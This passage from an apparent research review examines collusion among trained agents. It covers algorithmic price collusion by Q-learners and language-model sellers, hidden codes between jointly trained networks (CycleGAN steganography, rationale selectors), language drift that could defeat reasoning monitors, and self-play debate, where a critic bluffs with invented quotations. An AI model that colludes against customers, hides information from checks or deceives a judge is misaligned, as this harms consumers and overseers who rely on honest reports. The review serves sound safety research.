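Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to poor exploration. If a learner rarely tries undercutting, or tries it only while its rival is behaving randomly, it may never discover that undercutting is profitable.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that high prices can arise this way. Their learners start with every entry at zero. For a limited time they experiment, picking each price with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where a larger β makes their choices more random. Afterwards they always charge the price with the highest entry. If every firm happens to choose the same high price in every experimental round, the entry for that price grows while the entries for lower prices stay at zero, so the firms go on charging it forever.

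The probability of this sequence gives a lower bound on the probability of lasting high prices:

P ≥ ∏*ₜ* ∏*ᵢ* 1 / (1 + *m* exp(−*y*/β)).

The product runs over every experimental round *t* and every firm *i*, *m* is the number of other prices, and *y* is a minimum value for the high price's entry at that point. In the first two rounds *y* is zero, so with 15 prices each firm has a 1 in 15 chance of choosing the high one. For two firms, the bound is therefore at most (1/15)⁴, or 1 in 50,625. Chica and colleagues call it crude because it counts only one of many routes to high prices. The bound shows that accidental high prices are possible but not how common they are. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during early exploration can determine whether the firms end up at the high price or the competitive one.

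High prices don't require memory either. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studied Q-learners that cannot see past actions and so cannot deliberately punish them. In simulations, they alternated between phases of cooperation and defection. A learner that explored more than its partner discovered sooner that defecting is profitable, and took advantage of its partner. Even so, Conjeaud proved that if owners choose exploration rates in their own interest, both always earn more than they would at the competitive outcome.

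Calvano and colleagues answered the criticism in 2023. They distinguished genuine collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the learners have failed to find a profitable undercut. They classed their 2020 results as genuine, citing how the learners responded to forced undercutting and how collusion depended on the discount factor.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this interpretation by stopping all learning and examining the finished tables. When they forced one learner to *raise* its price, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier. This pattern doesn't rule out punishment, since a punishment rule could respond to any departure from the agreed price.

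The return to high prices was also weak evidence. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same pattern from all 225 situations, so those pairs would have returned to it after any disturbance, whether or not it deserved punishment. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, though more slowly.

The most telling test was to calculate the best possible strategy against each frozen partner, which is an exact version of training one side alone. Switching to that strategy raised a learner's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. In five pairs trained under Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4 percent. The learners also responded badly to a partner that really did punish. 77 percent of them undercut a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, doing so within four rounds and setting off permanent retaliation.

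These results favor the critics. The learners respond to a single undercut in a way that makes it unprofitable, but a better-planned series of price cuts would be profitable, and the learners never learned to make one. Both firms still gain at their customers' expense, so this is collusion under the definition used here, even without effective punishment.

How high prices arise matters more for preventing them. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let learners that maximize only current profit update the values of prices they had not charged, using estimates of what those prices would have earned. Prices fell to the competitive level. But less exploration doesn't always lead to higher prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offered 200 prices instead of 15 without lengthening the training, the learners explored each situation less. Average prices fell from 64 percent to 23 percent of the way from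 the competitive price to the price that maximizes joint profit.

### Learners with neural networks

Q-learners need about a million rounds to reach high prices in this market, which would take more than a century if prices changed once an hour. Frick tested a faster method, soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. The two firms' networks shared no weights. After 50,000 rounds, the average profit gain was about 30 percent, far below the 85 percent that Calvano and colleagues' learners reached.

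A one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36 percent of Frick's tests. In those cases, the rival typically cut its price for one round, and then both prices gradually rose again. But undercutting had already been unprofitable in 41 percent of tests after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so the 36 percent figure doesn't show on its own that the networks had learned from training to punish undercutting. In most of the remaining tests, the undercut gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent, so the networks had only a weak incentive to learn to undercut.

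Frick also tried proximal policy optimization, the policy gradient method from which GRPO developed. The learners' profit gain passed 80 percent in about 5,000 rounds because they charged high prices whatever their rival did. Each learner could have earned more by undercutting the other. Learning only from their own reward should eventually have led them to do this, but high prices could persist for a long time first. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), which simulated a market with the same method and a neural-network form of Q-learning, found that prices rose even when learners had limited information about their competitors' prices.

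### Rivals from another training run

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the swap test that Eschenbaum and colleagues had used on pricing programs, with 2,000 random pairings of frozen learners. Collusion broke down again, and prices fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way between the competitive price and the price that maximizes joint profit. They fell just as far when both learners came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so to collude, the learners also needed compatible responses to all the other prices they might encounter on the way there.

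If the learners keep learning after the swap, collusion can recover. In Calvano and colleagues' test, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return to a fairly high level, but it took so many rounds that they doubted this would be practical in a real market.

Collusion carried over better to new rivals when the programs had less information. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own previous price, the price level it had learned stayed almost unchanged against new rivals. Such a program cannot detect an undercut, so a rival trained to exploit it should be able to undercut it without being punished.

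In a simple enough game, a learner can also learn a policy that colludes with many partners. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) used a market with only six prices in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, where the cheaper seller wins every customer and the jointly best price is 4. Their Q-learner learned Pavlov, the same policy as in the shared-table proof. Pavlov charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charges 1. Against itself it keeps the price at 4, and it can also collude with other reinforcement learners.

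The one-round punishment works here because it is severe. Two sellers charging 4 earn 120 each per round. A seller that undercuts earns 180 in that round but only 30 in the punishment round, so undercutting isn't profitable if the discount factor is at least two-thirds.

Normann and colleagues then let people decide whether to use the algorithm. Although it colluded reliably with itself, giving people access to it did not lead to collusion. By the last of five repeated games, prices were lower than in markets where people had no algorithm, partly because some participants undercut the algorithm.

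When a model plays both sides with shared weights, its training partner always has the same habits, so habits that work only with a particular partner don't prevent collusion.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can keep prices high without any training in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient sellers running the same model, DeepSeek-R1, charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price, and two sellers running a newer closed model charged 57 percent more.

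Using models of different sizes did not meaningfully deter collusion. In one recorded line of reasoning, the larger model planned to set its price just below the smaller model's price of 1.80, still well above the competitive level of about 1.47.

Instructions had a much larger effect. When two patient sellers were told to avoid collusion, but not how, prices fell to 29 percent below the competitive level. Q-learners cannot read instructions, so they can't be controlled this way.

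*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared markets in which all the sellers ran the same model with markets that mixed models, and found that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. Identical sellers might more easily settle on a price and predict each other's reactions, but a mixed market could be more collusive if one model tends to hold prices high and another tends to follow. Models of roughly equal capability behaved very differently, so which models are present may matter more than whether they match.

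These experiments do not support the idea that language models collude on prices only with their own copies. If different models also keep prices high together, the cause may be something they share, such as knowledge of how pricing works. The experiments also do not show what would happen if developers trained the models on their profits.

### Two players against a third

In *Winning at Any Cost*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021) tested whether two learners would team up against a third in three-player rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game. A player that beats both others gets 2, and the losers get −1 each. If two players beat the third, they get 0.5 each and the third gets −1. If all three choose the same move or three different moves, everyone gets 0.

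Two players can gain by never choosing the same move. If they pick one of the three possible pairs of different moves at random, then whatever the third player does, it loses 1 point against one pair, gains 0.5 against another and scores 0 against the last. It therefore loses one-sixth of a point per game on average.

When three neural-network Q-learners played only for their own rewards, each averaged about zero. Schlechtinger and colleagues describe this as collusion between all three, but three players choosing at random would also average zero. The coalitions of two appeared when two of the players had help. In one version, a player sent its move to its partner before the partner chose. In the other, the researchers rewarded two players for keeping the third from winning. In both versions, the pair did better than the third player from roughly the fifth training episode to the fortieth,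 but in most runs the advantage then faded.

The shared-reward version comes close to crediting both players with the sum of their rewards, so that training should produce a coalition. The message version is harder to interpret, because the pair's higher average could come from one member using the message to exploit the other. A player that knows its partner will choose rock does best for itself by choosing paper. Against a random third player, it then gains an average of 0.83 per game and its partner loses 0.67, while the third player still loses 0.17.

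## Do models trained together develop signals that only they understand?

Two of the rock-paper-scissors players formed a coalition when the researchers let one of them send its move to the other. Learners can also invent their own signals, and often do when they share a reward.

### How two learners settle on a code

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, picks an object. Both get a reward of 1 if it is the object the sender saw and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this a signaling game or referential game. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes versions in which neural networks play both parts and the signal is a string of symbols that means nothing when training starts.

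Suppose there are two objects, a red ball and a blue ball, which are equally likely, and two signals, A and B. Let *d* be the probability that the sender sends A for red minus the probability that it sends A for blue. Let *e* be the probability that the receiver picks red after A minus the probability that it picks red after B. The expected reward is then

½ + ½*de*.

At the start, *d* and *e* are close to zero, and the players do no better than guessing. But chance will usually give each player a slight tendency. If both numbers are 0.1, the receiver earns a little more by picking red after A, which raises *e*, and a higher *e* rewards the sender for raising *d*. Both rise to 1, and A comes to mean red. If both start at −0.1, they fall to −1 and A comes to mean blue, which works just as well. If the signs differ, the number closer to zero changes sign, and both then move toward 1 or −1 together.

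A sender from a run where A means red would fail every time with a receiver from a run where A means blue. With ten objects and ten signals, there are 3,628,800 ways to give each object its own signal, and a sender and receiver that had each picked one at random would understand each other on one object in ten on average. Neither player needs to start with a meaning for any signal. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) describes meaning as a property of the signal system as a whole.

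Such a code isn't collusion, because nobody loses from it. But players that are supposed to oppose each other could collude by using one to arrange a truce.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in the right order to build a stack for each color. A player can spend a turn on a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which self-play agents can come to use a hint of "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card".

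Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how poorly such conventions work between agents trained separately. They trained 12 agents with an existing self-play method called SAD, varying the network design and the random seed, then paired them with each other. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with the others. In one mismatched pair, one agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

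Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, makes such conventions useless during training. Swapping the colors leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so in each game the program shuffles the colors separately for each player. A hint that one copy gives as "blue" may reach the other as "green". Ordinary self-play maximizes *J*(π, π), the expected score when a policy π plays with a copy of itself, while Other-Play maximizes the average of *J*(π, φ(π)) over random color shuffles φ.

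| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with an extra prediction task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, agents predicted whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown, which encouraged them to rely on what hints literally revealed. All four methods scored about the same when agents played with their own copies, so someone who looked only at self-play scores would not have noticed the private conventions or their disappearance.

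In a simpler game, avoiding conventions does lower the score. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 with their training partners, but they average 0.11 with self-play agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 with any agent trained the same way.

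Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The researchers had picked that self-play agent for its cross-play results, and it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. An auditor who replaces one copy with a partner from the same training recipe could therefore miss a convention that the recipe tends to produce.

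Shuffling removes only the conventions that depend on what it shuffles. One Other-Play agent used a hint of *any* color to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives every reordering of the colors. The designer also has to know which features are interchangeable. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) had agents discover suitable relabelings themselves, which improved cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used no relabelings. It trained a series of agents, each learning to play with the previous one, and got competitive results with unfamiliar partners. A debate in English has no exact counterpart to swapping colors, because replacing a word usually changes the argument.

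### Two codes that nobody wanted

Hanabi players are free to invent conventions. In two other systems, jointly trained networks passed information in a form that defeated the designers' purpose.

CycleGAN is a method for translating one kind of image into another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turns maps into photographs. Two further networks judge whether the results look real. To make *F* keep the content of each photograph *x*, training also minimizes

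‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖,

the difference between the original and the version that *G* reconstructs from the map, along with the same quantity for maps.

The reconstructions included details that the maps did not appear to contain. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid gray, but the reconstruction had every dot in place. *F* had encoded the details in the map as faint variations that people could hardly see. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the map, or saving it as a compressed JPEG file, ruined the reconstruction.

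The reconstruction term rewarded this code. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a map with no hidden information can't contain enough detail to recover the original. The networks could lower the error further only by hiding the missing detail in the map. As training went on, *G* responded to ever smaller changes in the map, which Chu and colleagues interpreted as cooperation with *F*.

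Some text classifiers are designed to explain their decisions. One network selects a few words from a text, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Both are trained to make the predictions accurate, in the hope that the selected words will be the reasons for the classification. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that the two networks could also predict accurately by using a code. For example, the selector could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, and the predictor could then classify every review correctly without seeing any of the reasons for its verdict.

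They found signs of such a code in an earlier system, which they trained on reviews of how beers look. It tended to select color words, such as "dark-brown/black color" for a favorable review and "yellow" for an unfavorable one. Most reviews begin with the color, so a selector can use some colors to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The code didn't generalize well, with an accuracy of 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a network that read the full text.

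In a clearer case, a selector first predicted the verdict from the whole review and then chose which words to show the predictor. The predictor was right 87.0 percent of the time, but a separate network that saw only the words left out was right 85.8 percent, so the real evidence was still among them. Yu and colleagues then added that separate network to training as an opponent and rewarded the selector for making it fail. The opponent's accuracy fell to 73.6 percent, while the predictor's fell only to 85.3 percent. In a related test on reviews covering several aspects of each beer, the share of selected words that matched human annotations rose from 68 to 86 percent.

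Both cases come close to collusion. The designers relied on *G* to check that the map kept the photograph's content, and on the predictor to check that the selected words were informative. In each case the pair improved its score while the check failed, to the detriment of anyone who wanted a faithful map or a real explanation. But these networks shared an objective from the start, so unlike debaters, they had no conflict to overcome.

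### How much communication survives a conflict of interest

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither directly lowers the sender's payoff nor commits the sender to anything. Crawford and Sobel analyzed cheap talk in 1982. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) uses a version in which the sender knows a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action *y*. The receiver earns −(*y* − *x*)², so it wants *y* to equal *x*. The sender earns −(*y* − *x* − *b*)², so it wants *y* to exceed *x* by the bias *b*.

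If the receiver believed every message, the sender would exaggerate by *b*, so full honesty is not an equilibrium. Vague messages can still be credible. Suppose *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *b* is 0.1, and the sender reports only whether *x* is below 0.3 ("low") or above it ("high"). The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the sender's ideal choice is 0.4, which is equally far from both. The sender therefore does better by reporting "low" when *x* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

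In general, the cutoff for two messages is ½ − 2*b*. The "low" range shrinks as the conflict grows and vanishes at *b* = ¼. Beyond that point, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the equivalent in reinforcement learning as a channel the agents ignore.

Learners can reveal more than this theory predicts. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen simulated a Q-learning sender and a receiver that always chose the best response to the sender's current behavior. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender never settled on a strategy. It kept learning to exaggerate, the receiver kept adjusting, and the meanings of the messages cycled. The messages still conveyed more information than in the best equilibrium, and both players earned more. But these players share an interest in keeping the action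 near *x*, while opponents in a constant-sum game have no shared interest.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) varied the rewards and kept the game the same. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only its own values for the items. They could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, and prosocial agents learned from the sum of both rewards.

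The prosocial agents reached 99 percent of the best possible joint reward with the symbols and 95 percent with no communication. The symbols did not help the selfish agents, which reached 75 percent with them and 77 percent without. The researchers then trained a classifier to recover the second agent's hidden values from the messages. It was right 81 percent of the time for prosocial pairs and 25 percent for selfish pairs, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Most of the selfish agents' messages repeated a single symbol. Whether debaters learned a truce also depended on whether they were rewarded individually or jointly.

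The prosocial codes were also specific to each pair. When one agent learned alongside five prosocial partners, symbol use was only weakly correlated across pairs, with correlations from about −0.2 to 0.3.

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They read Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but this overstates the theorem, since two messages remain credible up to a bias of ¼. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion that language needs cooperation, arguing that communication depends on whether both agents benefit from it. When they slightly changed the negotiation game, selfish agents did communicate.

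They also measured communication across the whole range of conflict. In their main game, the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the angle between the targets sets the degree of conflict. The sender sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each player's loss depends on how far that point is from its own target. Communication declined as the angle grew. It was negligible from 120 degrees upward, and at 180 degrees, where the game is constant-sum, the messages were uninformative.

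If the loss is the distance in degrees, we can explain why communication fades well before the targets are 180 degrees apart. When the receiver learns nothing, it and the sender each have an average error of 90 degrees. When the receiver learns the truth, it goes to its own target, and the sender's error equals the angle between the targets. Once that angle passes 90 degrees, the sender would do better to send noise. At 180 degrees the two errors always add up to 180, so anything that reduces the receiver's error increases the sender's by the same amount.

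The same reasoning applies to any two-player constant-sum game. A sender can always protect itself by sending messages unrelated to what it knows, so at equilibrium its messages give its opponent no advantage. Two debaters with rewards of *r* and 1 − *r* therefore have no incentive to develop a private code.

If attacking carries a penalty, both debaters would gain from a truce, but in a single debate, signaling a truce doesn't make it worth keeping. A private code becomes useful if joint credit or repeated debates make a truce worth keeping and the debaters need to agree on its terms.

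The judge could also learn to collude with a debater. If the judge is trained too, and rewarded for correct verdicts, then it and whichever debater is defending the right answer are rewarded for the same verdict. The two could develop a code like the one in the beer reviews, and the verdicts would be correct for reasons that no person could follow. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge's weights, so it couldn't learn such a code.

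### Language models that drift away from English

The agents in most of these experiments started with meaningless symbols, but language models start with human language, so a private code would probably begin as a change in how they use ordinary words. Researchers call this language drift. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of grammar and meaning when training maximizes reward on a task. To limit drift, it suggests freezing some of the model's layers or penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point.

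Lazaridou and colleagues observed drift in 2020 when they trained small language models together on referential games. Some words shifted in meaning. More recent work concerns models that train alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning *z* before giving an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and that earn reward only if the answer is correct. The expected reward is the average of

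π(*y* | *x*) = Σ*_z* π(*y* | *x*, *z*) π(*z* | *x*),

where *y* is the correct answer. The reasoning affects the reward only through the answer that follows it. Any wording that leads to the same answer earns the same reward, and Sullivan and Koller proved that drift under such training has no upper limit. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does impose one.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, and it grows without bound as a model becomes certain of one answer, even if its prose stays readable. They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, and that the theorem does not establish how much drift practical training requires.

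In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, models' reasoning drifted further from ordinary English under reinforcement learning than under imitation when the task was new to them. Separate runs from the same model on the same data drifted in different ways, so Sullivan and Koller warn that a model from one run might be unable to monitor the reasoning of a model from another. In self-play, two roles that share weights would drift together, so one could still understand the other after outsiders no longer could. In a debate, a judge with fixed weights should slow this drift, because the speeches have to persuade a reader who knows only ordinary English. That pressure does not apply to reasoning the judge never sees.

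### Traits that pass between copies without a message

Related models can also influence one another without developing a code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes. In one example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, although the data contained no references to cats.

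Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small weight changes into changes in output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. A student that starts from the same weights and reduces the squared difference moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is

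Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore pulls the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it can occur without them, though they help a great deal when students learn from numbers generated by a teacher. The table shows Tang and colleagues' results for small Pythia models, compared with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

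| What teacher and student share | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | 97% | 35.3 points |
| **Starting weights, but not data order** | 47% | 6.0 points |
| **Data order, but not starting weights** | 16% | 1.9 points |
| **Neither** | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the teacher's favorite animal. In another method, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage to building the teacher and student from the same model, and teachers built from a different model sometimes passed on more of their preference.

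Subliminal learning isn't collusion, because the student is only imitating a teacher whose weights are fixed, the teacher gets no reward if the student picks up its preference, and the two models were never supposed to oppose each other. But the effect could spread collusion that started elsewhere. Suppose a developer finds that a model has become a lenient reviewer, removes every review from its output and trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The new copy might still inherit some of the leniency. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colors, so we don't know whether a habit like leniency passes on as easily.

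## Do debaters trained by self-play go easy on each other?

Researchers have trained language models to debate copies of themselves in several experiments since 2023. The models learned to argue more persuasively, and in the two most recent experiments the critics became more hostile. None of these experiments found debaters going easy on each other, but the rewards gave them almost no incentive to do so.

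### Why debate was expected to favor honesty

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so training on wins and losses will favor honesty.

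One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a weak judge could settle a question it can't answer alone. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice gives a count for each half of it, and they repeat the process. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

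Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this for a judge whose computation is limited to an amount that grows polynomially with the size of the question. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking answers without a debate, because their solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them. If the judge watches a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes working out the best move in many board games.

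All of this depends on Bob's opposition. If he concedes, or points to a half that Alice counted correctly, her false total stands.

Irving and colleagues recommended self-play partly because it keeps the debaters equally strong as they improve. A much more capable debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it works) from earlier turns, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. If the debaters' rewards ever favored a truce, the same access could help them coordinate it.

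"AI safety via debate" tested debate without trained debaters. A search program chose the pixels for both players, so they couldn't learn to go easy on each other. The players revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When the players chose the six pixels, it sided with the honest player on 88.9 percent of the images.

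### Two early training experiments

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a version of Claude 2 to argue both sides of two-choice questions about stories. The judge, another model, could not read the stories. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer. If the judge gave answer A a 2 and answer B a 0.5, the debater for A earned 1.5 and the debater for B earned −1.5.

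Radhakrishnan also gave each argument a bonus from a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a response. With this bonus, the total reward was no longer constant, so both debaters could gain at once, for example by adopting a tone that the preference model scored highly. However, they never saw each other's arguments, so neither could respond to the other's restraint. Later runs without the bonus gave similar results.

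The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, so it is unclear whether stronger debaters made its verdicts more accurate.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same kind of question but did not train the judge on their debaters' arguments. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, with a variant of direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. At each turn, they sampled two speeches for the same side and played out the rest of the debate from each. If the judge's average final confidence in that side was *r*₀ after one speech and *r*₁ after the other, they trained the model to prefer the first with probability

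P = 1 / (1 + exp(−7(*r*₀ − *r*₁))).

For confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, this gives about 80 percent. The formula contains only one side's reward, so each debater is credited only for its own reward, which favored attacking in the earlier truce example.

The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5 percent of debates and quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but the debaters' rebuttals seemed to add little to it. The judge was right in 77 percent of debates, and in 75 percent of cases where the two models argued without seeing each other's speeches. It was just as accurate on one-round debates, in which neither side could reply.

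Debaters that were going easy on each other might also write useless rebuttals. But Arnesen and colleagues offer two simpler explanations, that the debaters were bad at rebutting or that the judge didn't benefit from reading rebuttals. The results don't show which of these three explanations is right, though a model that supports its case with more and more evidence isn't obviously holding back.

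### A critic that stopped conceding

Kenton and colleagues published the most informative experiment on this question in August 2026. In it, Alice solved mathematics problems and Bob criticized her solutions. One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Each player reasoned before writing, and neither the judge nor the other player saw that reasoning.

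Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In one, there was no Bob, and Alice only had to convince the judge. In the other, a program rewarded her for matching the known answer. The table shows her accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge, without a critic** | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as she learned to fool the judge |
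| **Judge, after reading Bob's critique** | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| **Known answers** | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadiness after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

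Bob often conceded that Alice's solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so late in training. His default prompt called him an "Honest Broker", told him to confirm correct solutions, and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. Another prompt told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way with either prompt.

Bob's reward gives him a reason not to concede. Suppose Alice is right. If Bob concedes, the judge gives her all eight votes and he earns nothing. If he instead complains about the wording of the problem and wins one vote, he earns 0.125, so training will favor the complaint even though he still loses the debate. Kenton and colleagues saw Bob make such complaints. He would argue, for example, that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex, which sometimes won him a few votes but rarely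 a majority. He also learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped.

Bob's early concessions are the closest thing in this experiment to going easy on an opponent, and self-play removed them. A concession gives Alice reward that Bob can't recover. But most of the concessions may have been honest. Alice was right about three-quarters of the time at her peak, so a truthful critic would have conceded in most debates. Kenton and colleagues describe the change but don't give concession rates or separate concessions to correct solutions from concessions to wrong ones.

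In cross-play between nearby checkpoints, later Bobs did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25 percent of training, and later Alices did better against the same Bob until about 40 percent. After that, neither player improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. If Bob had been learning to go easy on Alice, she should have won more often against later versions of him. But the comparisons covered only short stretches of training, so they could have missed this change if it was very gradual.

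### Keeping the critic from overwhelming the judge

Kenton and colleagues had to restrain Bob rather than encourage him. To stop him from winning with the long critiques described earlier, they tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and training stayed stable under all three. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy didn't suffer. However, a critic with only 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

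Bob became more dishonest when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. He then relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters. When Alice was allowed to reply, she also turned to capitals and accusations, but her reply still helped the judge. With it, Alice's accuracy with the weaker judge nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no reply.

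With the same weak judge, Kenton and colleagues ran a test that comes close to prompting the players to collude. They told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer and Bob to mislead the judge, which meant defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right. If both had obeyed, Bob would have helped her wrong answers win. He would have lost reward by helping, so this would not quite have been collusion.

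At first, Bob often missed or accepted blatant errors in Alice's mathematics. As training continued, Alice ignored her instructions and solved the problems correctly, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary prompts. Bob kept inventing errors in her work. Kenton and colleagues do not report how often he still defended a wrong answer by the end, so it is unclear whether he, like Alice, abandoned the deception.

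### Draws and untrained critics

The preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training Alice without a critic, and possibly worse. This could look like evidence of a truce, since a truce would be worthwhile if the reward for draws were high enough.

But Kenton and colleagues mention these runs in only one sentence. Their appendices discuss two other methods that failed, but not this one, and the paper doesn't explain how draws were scored or how often they happened. Draws can also slow learning without any collusion. If a draw gives each player 0.5 and the judge calls a draw whenever it is unsure, Alice will get the same 0.5 for many correct and incorrect solutions, and she will learn little about which are better. Showing collusion would therefore take more than poor accuracy, such as evidence that draws became more common on solutions with obvious errors.

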